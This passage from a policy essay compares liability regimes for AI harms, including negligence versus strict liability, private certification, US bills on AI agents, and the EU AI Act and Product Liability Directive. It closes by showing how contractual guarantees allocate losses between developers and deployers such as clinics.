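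Ramakrishnan doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem. If plaintiffs no longer had to prove carelessness, evidence that the model had caused the harm would be even more damaging to the developer. For example, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it instead lets anyone download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, so the more dangerous kind of release can carry less legal risk for the developer.

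Weil, who favors strict liability, argues that negligence law doesn't cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. If courts accepted both positions, negligence would cover many of the losses that Guerra and colleagues want manufacturers to bear, though a developer could still avoid liability by convincing a jury that it had been careful.

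Legislatures could also make developers pay extra damages if they failed to discover and disclose the harm they caused, or didn't hire independent investigators, as Ramakrishnan suggests. The paper concludes that this probably wouldn't be enough, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks and give independent parties the power to check. A conditional guarantee could penalize a failure to investigate in a similar way, on a smaller scale. For example, the clinic's contract might require an annual study of missed diagnoses and remove the $300,000 cap if the developer skipped it.

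### Certification, catastrophes and rogue agents

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes replacing some lawsuits with private inspection. A government commission would license several private bodies to certify developers and audit them once a year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's license, every developer it had certified would lose protection, which should make developers wary of choosing the most lenient body.

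Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology like the telephone network, and fraud victims can't sue the phone company. Ball also doubts that judges and juries should write the first safety standards, and notes that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims. Critics worry about what would replace the lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against letting blanket immunity in exchange for certification displace liability insurance, which it considers a less crude tool. If developers chose and paid the private bodies, those bodies would also have a conflict of interest like the one critics see in AIUC-1. And someone harmed by misuse could sue only the misuser, who might be untraceable or have no money. As a possible compromise, Ball suggests reducing or ending the protection for the largest harms, such as property damage above $500 million.

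The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wants developers to bear more liability. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Deployers would be exempt, and contracts requiring them to indemnify the developer would be void.

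Ramakrishnan has a general objection to strict liability for harm on this scale. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets might be able to release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and might survive.

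The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also covers less extreme harms. It would treat the developer of a powerful model as its manufacturer, and hold deployers jointly liable where their own conduct helped cause the harm. It would void promises to cover the developer's losses, but a developer could still promise to cover a clinic's losses. A way for people to control the model would not rule out a finding of defect if it was impractical to use under realistic conditions, as it would be for a reviewer with four seconds per summary.

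Two proposals from October 2026 concern AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that the act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

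### Europe's AI Act gives each side its own duties

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and its strictest general rules apply to *high-risk* systems. These include many AI medical devices and systems that employers use to rank job applicants. Software that suggests diagnoses will usually be high-risk, but a tool that only summarizes records may not be. The Act calls the developer of a high-risk system its *provider*.

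Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and the human oversight it needs. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limitations, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it.

Article 26 gives the deployer matching duties. A hospital must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties are much like the conditions in a guarantee, but the law would still require them if the hospital gave up the guarantee's protection.

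The Act therefore avoids the problem that Laufer and colleagues found with regulating deployers alone. But it lets the provider influence the deployer's duties. If the instructions require a specialist to re-examine every scan, a hospital without enough specialists may break the law by using the tool in its normal workflow. Article 14 limits this tactic by requiring the provider to make effective oversight possible, not just demand it. Green's objection still applies, however, because people may not be able to provide the oversight the rules assume.

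Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. For example, a company that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider. The chatbot's maker would have to cooperate with the company unless the maker had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system also becomes its provider, although the deployer and the original provider can agree to divide the duties differently.

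The EU has postponed these rules. They will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Until then, a hospital that wants detailed instructions or error rates may have to ask for them in its contract.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive protects the victim's claim

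The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive gives them that right by making manufacturers of software and other products strictly liable for defects. A tool that was on the market before the directive's start date stays under the older rules, but a substantial update after that date should bring it under the new ones.

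The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used it only for work, and loss of data that the victim never used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected would need another kind of claim.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules, which gives providers another reason to comply with the AI Act. According to the Directive's introduction, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

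Manufacturers responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If one company sells the diagnostic tool and another trained the defective model inside it, a patient in Lyon with €400,000 in damages could collect the full amount from either company. The company that pays can then seek *recourse*, meaning it recovers some or all of the money from the other under national law. The Directive expressly lets a manufacturer give up this right by contract when the software supplier is a small firm.

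Under the Directive, neither a contract nor a third party's carelessness can limit or exclude what a manufacturer owes the victim. If a doctor in Lyon approved the suggestion unread, the patient could still collect the full €400,000 from the tool's maker, which could then pursue the hospital under French law. A hospital that only uses the tool isn't a manufacturer, so patients suing the hospital must rely on national law and usually have to prove fault.

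### What a guarantee can still do

These laws and bills differ in who owes the injured person money before any guarantee applies.

| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to pay | The professional, if careless | The developer, or the deployer if the developer can't pay | Any manufacturer of the defective product or component |
| What the other party must do | Exercise independent judgment | Avoid substantial modification and intentional misuse | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep logs |
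| Who checks | A court, after someone sues | A court, after someone sues | Regulators, and a court if someone sues |
| If the other party fails | The developer may lose its immunity | The deployer is liable as a developer | The deployer risks a fine or a negligence claim, but the manufacturer still owes the victim |
| What an injured outsider can recover | Damages from the professional, and from the developer only if it isn't immune | Damages from the developer, and from a careless professional under state law | Full damages from any liable manufacturer, and from a deployer at fault |

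Under the RISE Act, a guarantee might be the only way to make a developer pay for ordinary errors. That would make it very useful to clinics, but developers would have less reason to offer one, because they would be taking on a cost the law had spared them. The guarantee would also need careful wording, because the bill blocks "any claim arising under State law" against an immune developer for an error, and a contract claim arises under state law. A court might decide that the claim concerns a broken promise rather than an error, but the clinic would be safer if the developer agreed not to use its immunity against the guarantee.

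Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would already be liable to the patient for harm caused by defects. A guarantee could still cover the clinic's malpractice costs, and the developer could probably attach conditions to that extra cover. The developer would have a much weaker case for taking away the clinic's rights under the bill because a usage report was late. Having an insurer back the guarantee would be especially useful, because the clinic would be liable in the developer's place only when the developer can't pay or is beyond the courts' reach.

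In Europe, a guarantee can determine whether the tool's maker or the hospital bears the loss after the patient has been compensated. The maker could promise not to seek recourse from the hospital if its doctors had passed an agreed test with planted errors. If they had passed, the maker would bear the full €400,000, even though the doctor in Lyon missed the clot. If they had failed, the maker could ask a French court to make the hospital pay part of that sum.
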